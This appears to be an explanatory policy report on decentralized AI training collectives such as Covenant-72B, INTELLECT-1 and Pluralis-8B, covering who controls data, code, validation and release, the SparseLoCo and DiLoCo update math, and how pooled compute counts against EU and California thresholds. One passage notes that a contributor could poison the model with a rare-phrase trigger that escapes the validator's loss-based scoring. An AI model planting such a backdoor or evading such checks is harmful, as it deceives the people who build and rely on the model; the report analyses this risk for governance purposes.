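# Decentralized AI training collectives: who is responsible for their models, how large their runs are, and whether any state can commit for them

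## What decentralized training collectives are and why responsibility is unclear

A decentralized training collective is a group of people and organizations that train one artificial intelligence model together, using computers that they own separately and connect over the ordinary internet. Most large language models come from a single company that does all the training in data centers it owns or rents, so anyone with a complaint about the model knows whom to contact. A collective may have no single organization to contact, because one party writes the software, others supply the chips under account names and receive payment through a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync), and a website that took no part in the training distributes the finished model.

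The largest decentralized training run on record as of March 2026, which produced a model called Covenant-72B, did not use laptops. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which are data-center hardware. Some advocates conclude that governments cannot reach a decentralized training network at all. *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, argues that a data center can be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized" and that a network of millions of laptops, phones and servers cannot. That may be right about some future network.

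### Training, weights and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a program uses to predict the next piece of text (a token) from the text before it. Training means finding good values for those numbers. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips usually do this by working through a batch of data, adjusting the weights slightly to fit it better, passing the adjustment to the other chips, and repeating this billions of times. The chips are mostly GPUs, processors first designed for graphics. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. Once a group publishes them for download ("open weights"), it cannot in practice recall the copies.

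Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then makes the model useful, either by showing it examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Different organizations can do the two stages. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name with 106 billion parameters. Its developers did only the post-training, starting with a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nous Research, another of the groups below, announced a similar plan in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, with a base model from ByteDance. So a model can have two makers in two countries, in addition to the people who lent GPUs.

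A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total number of FLOP that went into training is the usual measure of a run's size, and some laws use it to decide which models need oversight, on the theory that more computation roughly means more capability. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.)

### Distributed and decentralized training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, so the distance does not by itself make responsibility unclear. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity for a frontier run in one place. In decentralized training, a community provides the computers and no central entity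 coordinates the work. Both depend on the same recent algorithms, which let each site work alone for longer and then exchange much smaller updates, often cutting the traffic by a factor as high as 500.

The confusion has practical effects. Transformer uses "decentralized" for training that large firms spread across their own data centers, and reports that two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, think fears about it are overstated. They argue that only around a dozen companies own data centers able to deliver the compute for a frontier model, even across many sites, so a government has few companies to watch. This is a good argument about distributed training, but it doesn't help much with a model that dozens of strangers trained below the frontier, because the list of possible owners is far longer.

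Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by 2025, although developers had made it a goal. Their own example of a decentralized run, in which the company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1, was open only to approved participants. Under a strict definition, then, no run had qualified. A looser definition works better, in which decentralized training means training one model on compute that many independent parties supply over the internet, whether or not anyone coordinates them. Whether anyone does has to be established for each run, and is probably the most important fact for questions of responsibility.

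Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways a run can be centralized. A single server may merge everyone's updates, or an organization may direct and monitor each GPU. A group can remove the server and keep the organization. Engineers might fairly call that progress towards decentralization, but a court looking for a defendant would still find the same organization.

### The groups and what they do now

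Four of the five best-known collectives are start-ups with investors, although the name suggests something like a cooperative. In these four, the GPU owners are a loose group organized around a company. In the table, "whitelisted" means that someone approved each participant, and "permissionless" means that any machine meeting the technical rules could join.

| Group | Kind of body | Best-known run | Terms for contributors |
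| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime Intellect | Company (Prime Intellect, Inc.), San Francisco | INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Whitelisted; at most 14 machines at a time, with 112 GPUs |
| Nous Research | Start-up; its Psyche network uses the Solana blockchain | Consilience, 40 billion parameters | Whitelisted; Nous planned to pay contributors in tokens |
| Pluralis | Start-up | A run in June 2026, 8 billion parameters | Thousands of GPUs, from data-center models to gaming cards, by Fair Observer's account |
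| Covenant AI | Research organization working on the Bittensor blockchain | Covenant-72B, 72 billion parameters | Permissionless, with pay through a blockchain scheme |
| Gensyn | Start-up, with $43 million in funding by mid-2025 | None among the internet-trained models that Lidin and colleagues compare | — |

Prime Intellect has moved furthest from its original plan. In April 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024) described a venture that would let researchers collaborate on a shared decentralized platform. In a post that NFTgators quoted, its founders promised that anyone could contribute compute, capital and code and share in the "ownership and benefits" of the resulting models. By July 2026, when the company raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, Axios (2026) introduced it simply as an "agentic AI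 building platform".

The newer label fits Prime Intellect's business. In *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, the company claims more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. According to the investor-research firm Sacra, the revenue comes from renting out GPUs, managed model training, and running models and code for customers. In managed training, the customer brings a task and its data, and Prime Intellect supplies the machines and software. The finance company Ramp trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way to search spreadsheets. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) reports that the company's coding agent had passed 300,000 downloads since August.

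Prime Intellect still trains open models, but Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on up to 512 GPUs and mention congestion on InfiniBand, a fast network used inside data centers. This suggests a conventional cluster rather than a crowd of contributors. The funding announcement describes customers as owning the models they train and doesn't mention contributors owning anything. Much of the company's present work is legally simple because a managed-training sale is a contract between two identifiable firms. Responsibility for INTELLECT-1, which the company also coordinated, is harder to determine.

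Nous Research has kept closer to the original idea while building a similar commercial business. In April 2025 The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project* reported that the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm had supplied nearly all of the $50 million, and that Nous was opening a test version of Psyche. *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, from Nous Research, later presented the first production model that Nous had post-trained entirely on Psyche, using machines in several data centers. Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that by October 2026 Nous had raised another $90 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion and was launching a version of its Hermes agent for businesses. It put Nous's annual revenue at about $36 million in mid-September.

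In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated that six prominent decentralized training start-ups had raised about $145 million in total. Prime Intellect and Nous alone have now raised more than $300 million.

Pluralis has received much less money, $7.6 million in the same 2025 estimate. Its June 2026 run matters because it reportedly included consumer gaming hardware, which none of the larger runs did, but the report comes from an advocate and deserves some caution. Covenant AI differs from the others because its main product is a run whose participants it did not choose.

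### The roles in a run

Anyone looking for a responsible party in such a run has about six candidates. Covenant-72B shows most of them.

- The coordinator sets the model's design, the software and the rules. For Covenant-72B this was Covenant AI, whose researchers, with two colleagues at the Mila institute in Montreal, designed the model, prepared its data and published the results.
- A validator runs software that scores the work each machine sends in and decides which of it enters the model. In an average round of Covenant-72B, about 24 machines submitted work and the validator admitted about 17.
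- Contributors supply GPUs, as volunteers, for rent or for tokens. Lidin and colleagues count at least 70. They could only count account numbers on the blockchain, and since an account can change owners, the true figure may be higher.
- Token holders own the tradable units with which a blockchain network pays its contributors, and these units may carry votes. A contributor who keeps the pay becomes a token holder, and so does a stranger who buys some.
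- Funders put up the capital. They can overlap with token holders: the $1 billion figure in Nous's 2025 round was a valuation of a token that did not exist yet. Nvidia has invested in both Prime Intellect and Nous, and it makes the GPUs as well.
- A host offers the weights for download. The American company Hugging Face does this for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B.

Legal responsibility tends to follow control, knowledge or profit. A centralized company has all three, but in a decentralized collective they are split among several parties. Contributors run the software but cannot steer the model, and may know little about what it will be able to do. Token holders may profit without taking part in the run. The host can take the model file down but had no say in what it contains. The coordinator has the strongest connection to all three, so responsibility depends heavily on whether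 a run has a coordinator and where that coordinator is.

### What the groups want, and what worries researchers

The groups give broadly similar reasons for their work: wider access, shared ownership, and a counterweight to the largest companies. Lidin and colleagues argue that pooling cheaper, scattered machines lets people without a giant data center help build large models. Prime Intellect's founders promised shared ownership in 2024. Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis, writes in *Decentralized Training Looms* that his aim is an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few firms that supply foundation models.

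Long's essay also explains that these projects keep turning to tokens because volunteers have never assembled enough computing power. By his figures, the Folding@home project, in which people lent idle machines to medical research, briefly reached 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations a second) in 2020, while the GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would reach about 350 on a less strict measure. Bitcoin pays its participants, and in 2022 it drew about 17 gigawatts on average, roughly seventy times what Meta's GPUs would need. The comparison shows that payment attracts hardware, but not that the hardware could train a model, since Bitcoin machines do a different kind of calculation. The Block reported that Karan Malhotra, a co-founder of Nous, also favored this approach, calling a blockchain "really the only way" to organize so large a run.

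Some of these projects are designed partly to be hard to control. The Block describes Psyche as a network for training "censorship-resistant" models, and a network that is hard to censor would presumably be hard for a safety regulator to control too. Kryś and colleagues worry that if developers built a true peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly with no organization in charge, people could train and run models with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

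Their worry is conditional. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall, and they see benefits, including a check on concentrated power and ways to learn from private data without collecting it centrally. They also think governments may not need to act if such models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve. The condition also doesn't hold for the well-documented runs in the table, since INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B each have a named organization behind them. But a named organization may still be hard to hold responsible. It may have no assets or be in a country with no relevant law, and it may have lost all practical control once the weights were public.

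### The order of the questions

Someone who has to establish who is responsible for a run should therefore first find out who controlled each step, how much compute the run used, and how far it was from the frontier. Control matters because terms such as "developer" have to refer to something that a person or company did. Together, these facts determine which duties could apply and how much is at stake. Identifying the coordinator and its home country, and checking how the AI statutes apply to it, is worthwhile only once these facts are known.

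If the coordinator is missing, has no money or is out of reach, the next candidates for responsibility are the token holders and the people who supplied GPUs, and the tests for the two groups differ. Sanctions and export controls need separate treatment because they can bind people who don't know of any AI statute, and they are hard to obey when contributors are anonymous. The remaining questions are what an authority could still stop during or after a run, and whether any state could make and keep a promise on the collective's behalf. Covenant-72B is a useful case for all of these questions because it was large, open to anyone with the hardware, and paid its contributors through a blockchain.

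## How a training run over the internet works and who controls each step

Training for Covenant-72B ran in rounds of about 21 minutes. In each round, every peer (one contributor's machine or cluster) trained its own copy of the model independently and uploaded a compressed record of the changes. A validator chose which records to accept, and all the peers then used them to build the same new model. Covenant AI, the validator's operator, the contributors and a cloud storage company each controlled part of this cycle, to very different degrees.

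### Training alone

At the start of a round, all peers hold identical copies of the model's 72.7 billion parameters. One GPU has too little memory to train a copy, so each peer spreads its copy over its own GPUs, at least eight B200s. Each peer then takes 30 training steps without contacting anyone. Each step uses 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so a peer trains on almost 12 million tokens per round.

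Contributors supply the machines, but Lidin and colleagues chose the training text. They used DCLM, a collection of web text, for all but about the last 14 billion of the run's 1.1 trillion tokens. They finished with a blend that added instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic web pages. They prepared all the text in advance and put it in online storage, where each peer downloads its assigned portion.

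Only the contributor has physical control of this step. They can switch the machine off, feed it other text or rewrite the training program. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller run in which contributors received a basic script and could adapt it to their own hardware. But one contributor cannot halt the run by leaving, and the coordinator judges contributors by the updates they send in.

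### The update and its compression

After the 30 steps, the peer computes the difference between the model it started from and the one it now has:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ denotes the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, and $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$ denotes peer $r$'s parameters after $H = 30$ steps. Engineers call the difference $\Delta_r^{(t)}$ a pseudo-gradient because it replaces the gradient, which in ordinary training gives the direction of change for a single step.

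Uncompressed, this file would take up about 290 gigabytes. Covenant AI used a method called SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later rounds:

$$\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

$$e_r^{(t+1)} = \beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

$e_r$ is the error-feedback buffer, which stores changes that peer $r$ has not yet sent. It starts at zero, and the factor $\beta$, which Covenant AI set at 0.95, shrinks the older entries by 5 percent each round. Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ largest absolute values in each block of parameters and drops the rest. $Q$ rounds each remaining value to one of four levels, and the peer uploads the result, $\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$. The second equation puts whatever the upload left out back into the buffer, so a change that is too small to send in one round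 can build up until it is large enough.

The last equation produces the next shared model:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

$R$ is the number of peers whose work the validator has accepted. The outer learning rate, $\alpha$, sets how far the shared model moves, and it started at 1. With a single peer, no compression and $\alpha = 1$, the new shared model would be that peer's copy. With more peers, it is roughly the average of their copies.

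The saving is easy to check. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and keeps 64 values from each. A kept value needs 2 bits for its level and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. The uncompressed values take 32 bits each, so the ratio is

$$\frac{32 \times 4096}{64 \times (2 + 12)} = \frac{131072}{896} \approx 146$$

and the 290 gigabytes become about 2. In theory the positions need only about 7.4 bits each, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this limit added too much overhead.

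Discarding about 97 percent of the values did little damage to a small model in a test by Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), reported in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. The model had 512 million parameters and was trained by eight peers. Ordinary training, in which the machines synchronize at every step, reached a loss of 2.69 (loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). SparseLoCo sent about 3 percent of the values and reached 2.70. DiLoCo, the older method that INTELLECT-1 used, sent all of them and reached 2.76. Nobody has trained a second Covenant-72B in the ordinary way to check whether discarding more than 98 percent of the values damaged a model of that size.

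Covenant AI set every quantity in these equations. A contributor could change the compression on their own machine but would probably gain nothing, because the validator penalizes files in the wrong format.

### Scoring and selection

Each peer uploads its compressed file to its own storage account at Cloudflare, an internet services company, and gives the other participants read access. This avoids direct connections between contributors' machines, which firewalls often block. It also gives every contribution a reliable timestamp, which could help an investigator if the files still exist. However, all the traffic depends on one company. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the exchange would have stopped until Covenant AI moved it elsewhere, though other providers offer the same kind of storage. Lidin and colleagues fixed the computing time at 20 minutes per round and report an average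 of 70 seconds for everything else, so the GPUs were training about 94.5 percent of the time.

The validator's software, called Gauntlet, then estimates how much each update is worth. Its main test compares the model's loss with and without the update:

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - s\Delta_p, D)$$

$L$ is the loss on a small sample of text $D$, $\Delta_p$ is the update from peer $p$, and $s$ is a small step size. A positive score means the update made the model better at predicting the sample. Scoring takes a lot of computing, and in the 2025 run the validators could compare only five peers per round. The raw scores also fluctuate from round to round. Gauntlet therefore uses them only to rank the peers it has just tested, and feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a multiplayer-game rating system that can compare players who seldom meet.

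Because everyone can see the uploads, a peer could copy another's work. To counter this, Gauntlet compares how much a peer's update improves the model on the text assigned to that peer and on random text. The improvement should be greater on the assigned text if the peer trained on it, whereas a copied update shows no such difference. In the 2025 version, the validator keeps a running average of this comparison for each peer and multiplies it by the peer's rating. It also runs checks that take little compute on many more peers, to see whether a file arrived on time and in the right format and whether the peer's copy of the model has drifted from the validator's. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter.

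The final scores determine which updates enter the model and how many tokens each peer earns. In the 2025 design, the payment formula squares the scores so that someone with ten GPUs earns more by running one strong peer than ten weak ones.

For Covenant-72B, the team capped the number of accepted peers at 20 per round. On average, 16.9 out of 24.4 were accepted, so the validator was evidently rejecting updates even when there was room. Lidin and colleagues give failed checks and low quality as typical reasons. They also wanted a few more active peers than places, so that a replacement would be ready whenever someone left. The 70 or more accounts could belong to fewer than 70 people, because the payment formula discourages an operator from registering several accounts but does not prevent it.

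Whoever runs the validator can keep any peer out of the model. Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant AI used, allows several validators and combines their scores to set the pay. In the 2025 system, though, the validator with the largest stake (tokens that it puts at risk as a guarantee) alone supplied the list of accepted peers and the saved copy from which newcomers started. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification that later versions could decentralize. Their account of Covenant-72B again has one validator making the selection, and it doesn't name the operator. Without the validator's list the peers would have no common set of updates to average, so switching it off would presumably have halted the run. (Who holds the keys to the blockchain itself is a separate matter.)

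Contributors also have some power over the model. Gauntlet measures whether an update lowers the loss, and the 2025 paper lists malicious behavior that escapes this scoring as one of the remaining risks. For example, a contributor might train the model to respond differently to one rare phrase, which would hardly affect its loss on ordinary text. Averaging with about 16 other updates would weaken the effect but might not remove it. The team guarded against a cruder attack, in which one enormous update swamps the others, by scaling every update relative to the median size.

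### Averaging and changes during the run

Each peer downloads the accepted files, averages them and applies the last equation itself. A contributor could use a different list of files or skip a round, but their copy of the model would then drift from the validator's and their later updates would score badly. Covenant AI can therefore change the rules without access to anyone's machine. It publishes the change, the validator applies it, and peers that do not follow it lose their pay.

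The team used this power several times, and contributors who disagreed could only leave. Around step 80,000, fewer peers had joined than the team had planned for, so it stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps to extend the training. When progress began to stall around step 110,000, the team cut $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65.

Contributors had no part in the later fine-tuning or release. The team fine-tuned the model offline on about 14.8 billion text tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and other material to make a chat version. It released the original and chat versions under an Apache license, which lets anyone use and modify them. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during fine-tuning, but Lidin and colleagues mention no training of that kind.

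### INTELLECT-1: approved peers and direct exchange

The run that Prime Intellect coordinated in late 2024 had the same cycle of separate training and periodic averaging, but no validator. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe up to 14 peers, each with eight H100 GPUs (an older Nvidia model), that trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then averaged their pseudo-gradients directly with one another. The method was DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It makes no selection of the largest values, and it adds momentum, a running memory of earlier rounds:

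$$m^{(t)} = \gamma m^{(t-1)} + \bar{\Delta}^{(t)}$$

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\left(\bar{\Delta}^{(t)} + \gamma m^{(t)}\right)$$

$\bar{\Delta}^{(t)}$ is the average of the pseudo-gradients, $m$ is the memory, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of it that carries over. Momentum helps when successive rounds push the model in the same direction. Sarfi and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87 without momentum, and they think SparseLoCo can work without it because the store of unsent changes has a similar effect.

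Prime Intellect shortened each number from 32 bits to 8 and reports a 400-fold reduction in traffic, which includes a factor of 100 from exchanging updates only once every 100 steps. Covenant AI's figure of 146 leaves out the equivalent saving. Counted the same way as Prime Intellect's, it would be about 4,400. A typical exchange in INTELLECT-1 took 103 seconds when all the peers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents. With peers on three continents, the GPUs were training 83 percent of the time.

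Prime Intellect had much more direct control over its peers than Covenant AI did. All the machines belonged to one private network, built with the commercial service Tailscale, and the network's administrator could have disconnected any of them. Each machine was supposed to signal a master record every two seconds, and machines that stayed silent for six seconds were removed. New peers joined only every few days, and the others paused while the newcomer downloaded the model. When four of twelve machines disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy. The team also changed the mix of training text about four-fifths of the way through.

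Jaghouar and colleagues describe no test of individual updates, so the run seems to have relied on approving the right contributors. A hostile contributor could probably have done more damage in this run than in Covenant-72B. Outsiders also can't necessarily identify the approved contributors. Thirty providers donated computing power, and the published acknowledgments name companies such as Hugging Face but list some people only by their online handles. Prime Intellect may have better records. It also shared the central work with another company, Arcee AI, which supplied tools for the post-training and has three staff among the report's co-authors.

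### INTELLECT-2: outside machines that generate answers

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between a central organization and outside contributors because most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at problems, and the machines running these attempts don't need to communicate with each other. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Outside machines downloaded the current weights, answered mathematics and programming questions, and sent back the answers. Trusted central machines then adjusted the weights, and relay servers distributed the new version. Consumer GPUs were good enough for the outside work.

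A contributor could try to cheat by using a smaller model, cutting answers short or picking easy questions. Prime Intellect's system, TOPLOC, makes each machine record a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. A formula based on the machine's address and the training step, not the contributor, chooses the questions. The validator also rejects an answer that ends where the model gave stopping a probability of 10 percent or less.

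Prime Intellect described this run as permissionless, and anyone could install the software and register a machine. But the machine then had to wait for an invitation from the orchestrator, a central program that also assigned tasks and could read logs and restart work. All the components of this coordination system ran in one cluster, except the contributors' machines and a shared ledger. The relay servers accepted traffic only from known machines and could blacklist any that misbehaved. The team considered letting contributors pass the weights directly to one another but decided against it, partly because this would have exposed the contributors' internet addresses.

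An outside contributor could therefore affect the model only through the answers they submitted, while Prime Intellect could change or stop the learning at any time. The ledger recorded the run's owner, but only as a cryptographic address, which still needs to be matched to a person or company. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a newer system that is just as centrally controlled, in which the contributors' machines never connect to each other or to the trainer. The trainer has the only data-center GPU and publishes new weights about every ten minutes.

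### Pluralis: a model in seven parts

In the three runs above, every contributor's machine held the complete model. Pluralis instead divides the model among machines, an approach called model-parallel training. Its run Pluralis-8B is almost certainly the one that Fair Observer dated to June 2026, although Pluralis' *What is Agora?* dates it to May. Pluralis cut the model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages and gave each peer one of them (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Text enters at the first stage, each stage passes its results to the next, and the last stage measures the error. Corrections then travel back through the stages. Several peers hold copies of each stage, so if one machine drops out, its work can go to another. Programs called trainers, which hold no part of the model, carry the results between stages and send more work to faster machines.

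This needs far more frequent communication than DiLoCo or SparseLoCo. According to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, one passage of text in Node0, an earlier Pluralis run, produced 67 megabytes of intermediate results at each handover. Sending them over an ordinary connection would take about five seconds, and a single pass through the whole model would take about three minutes. Training needs hundreds of thousands of passes. Pluralis therefore changed the model's design so that these results always follow a restricted pattern, which a peer can describe with about a hundredth of the numbers. This cuts each handover to about 0.05 seconds. In Pluralis-8B, peers with the same stage also average 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps, so they cover the whole stage once every 400 steps.

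The run lasted 40 days and involved 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. This confirms Fair Observer's point about gaming hardware, but not its figure of thousands of GPUs. That figure may have come from Node0, which involved more than 1,700. Contributors also supplied less of the computing than their number suggests. At one moment, when the project's public dashboard showed 61 machines, Pluralis itself was providing 92 percent of the computing power, though its share may have been different at other times.

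Pluralis could alter or halt the run at every step. A single program, the Authorizer, checked each contributor's software, admitted the machine and assigned it a stage. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, and contributors could join only the five in between. Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging, and new contributors started from saved copies in its storage. The dashboard lists all the trainers as Pluralis's own. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized", although they want later versions to work without central coordination.

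They also write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This is true of the contributors but can hardly be true of Pluralis, which had machines in every stage and saved all the parts. A contributor to Covenant-72B could have published an unfinished version of the model without asking anyone, whereas someone with one stage of Pluralis-8B cannot run the model. Pluralis hopes eventually to stop anyone from extracting a usable stage from a machine, so that the model's value stays with the network. If that worked, one party might no longer be able to publish the weights alone.

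### Control in the four designs

These arrangements are changing quickly. By September 2026 Pluralis had removed one point of control in a test of a 13-billion-parameter model, in which peers pass results directly to one another without central trainers. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo to a model split into stages, which would combine Covenant AI's compression with Pluralis's division of the model. In the four runs so far, the coordinator chose the data and wrote the code. The designs differ more in how they admit and pay contributors.

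| Who decides | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Pluralis-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Covenant AI | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, whose formula also assigns the questions | Pluralis |
| Code | Covenant AI; contributors can adapt their own copy | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Pluralis, whose Authorizer checks each contributor's software |
| Peers | Anyone may submit work; the validator accepts up to 20 updates per round | Prime Intellect approves each one | Anyone may register; the orchestrator sends invitations | Anyone with a fast enough connection may apply; the Authorizer admits them to the middle stages |
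| Payment | Tokens, according to validators' scores | None; contributors donated computing power | Rewards and penalties, according to the validator's checks | Shared ownership of the model is the stated aim |
| Release | Covenant AI, as open weights | Prime Intellect, as open weights | Prime Intellect, as open weights | Pluralis, which stores all the parts |

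## Counting the pooled compute against legal thresholds

Training Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the usual estimate, which can be calculated from two published numbers. This is almost five times the level at which the European Union starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and about a twentieth of the level at which it presumes systemic risk. What else belongs in the total is harder to determine, because dozens of contributors did the work, a validator discarded some of it, and the European Commission seems to have written its counting rules with a single developer in mind.

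### The basic estimate

A model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) each time it reads a text token. In training, it takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. If a model has $P$ parameters and reads $D$ text tokens during training, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6PD$$

and for Covenant-72B this gives

$$6 \times (72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

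The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. All three runs in the table below trained dense models. The formula overstates the compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The parameter and token counts come from Lidin and colleagues, and the last three columns show each run's compute as a multiple or fraction of a legal threshold.

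| Run | Parameters | Text tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU, general-purpose ($10^{23}$) | EU, systemic risk ($10^{25}$) | California ($10^{26}$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.6 | 1/170 | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.9 | 1/35 | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.8 | 1/21 | 1/210 |

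The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. That margin would not move any of the three runs across a threshold.

The number of parameters, which the groups tend to advertise, is a poor guide to training compute. The European Commission lists a model with only one billion parameters that took $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, more than Covenant-72B. Another, with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion text tokens and used more compute than Consilience. Small models can take a lot of compute because their developers often train them on far more text than any of these collectives used.

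### The three thresholds

The lowest threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, is an indicative one from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission generally regards a model above it as general-purpose if the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count however much compute it took. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can count, so the compute estimate for INTELLECT-1 doesn't settle whether it is general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on the guidelines. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in mid-2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above $10^{23}$ FLOP and another 126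 that might be.

The AI Act itself sets the $10^{25}$ threshold. The law presumes that a model above it has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which places the model in the systemic-risk category. A provider can try to rebut this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its *General FAQ* explains that this power is meant for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting it.

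A provider has to estimate compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross $10^{25}$ FLOP. Covenant AI could have forecast its total compute reasonably well from the start, because it had a fixed target for the number of text tokens. It could not forecast the finishing date, because nobody knows in advance who will join a permissionless run.

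California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The National Law Review notes that the law's most demanding duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Prime Intellect and Nous are far below that. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, so the thresholds may change.

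The EU guidelines may have changed since they were first published. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, refers to 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models and gives two dates for them, April 28 and July 18. The second may be an error for July 18, 2025, the date of the original. Mayer Brown still puts the indicative threshold at $10^{23}$. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a separate question-and-answer document from the Commission's AI Office, which covers compute thresholds and models that a second developer has modified. The finer counting rules below are worth checking against the current official text before relying on them.

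### Adding up the contributors' work

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the general-purpose test, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk test, it uses a broader cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Under the guidelines, when a developer creates a model by combining or averaging sets of weights, the compute that went into all of them counts toward the cumulative total. This rule fits a collective well because every round of Covenant-72B ended with an average of this kind. The contributors therefore can't treat their shares as many small models, each below the threshold. The narrower definition leads to the same result, since every accepted update changed the shared model.

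Rejected updates are less clear. On average 24.4 peers submitted work in a round of Covenant-72B and the validator accepted 16.9, so including the rejected work would multiply the total by about

$$\frac{24.4}{16.9} \approx 1.44$$

and raise it to $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. This is probably too high, because it assumes that every active peer really trained for the whole round, and a peer that copied someone else's update may have done very little.

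The narrow definition excludes most of the compute used for rejected updates, because those updates never reached the shared model. A small part might still count, since changes left in a peer's error-feedback buffer could enter the model later in an accepted update.

The Commission's guidelines do not mention rejected submissions from contributors, and two of its examples support different answers on whether their compute counts under the broad definition. If a developer generates 100 samples of text and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to make the selection. A validator that picks the best updates from a larger group is doing something similar. But the Commission leaves out failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and an update that arrived late or in the wrong format seems closer to that. Until the Commission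 addresses rejected submissions, the cautious course is to report totals with and without them.

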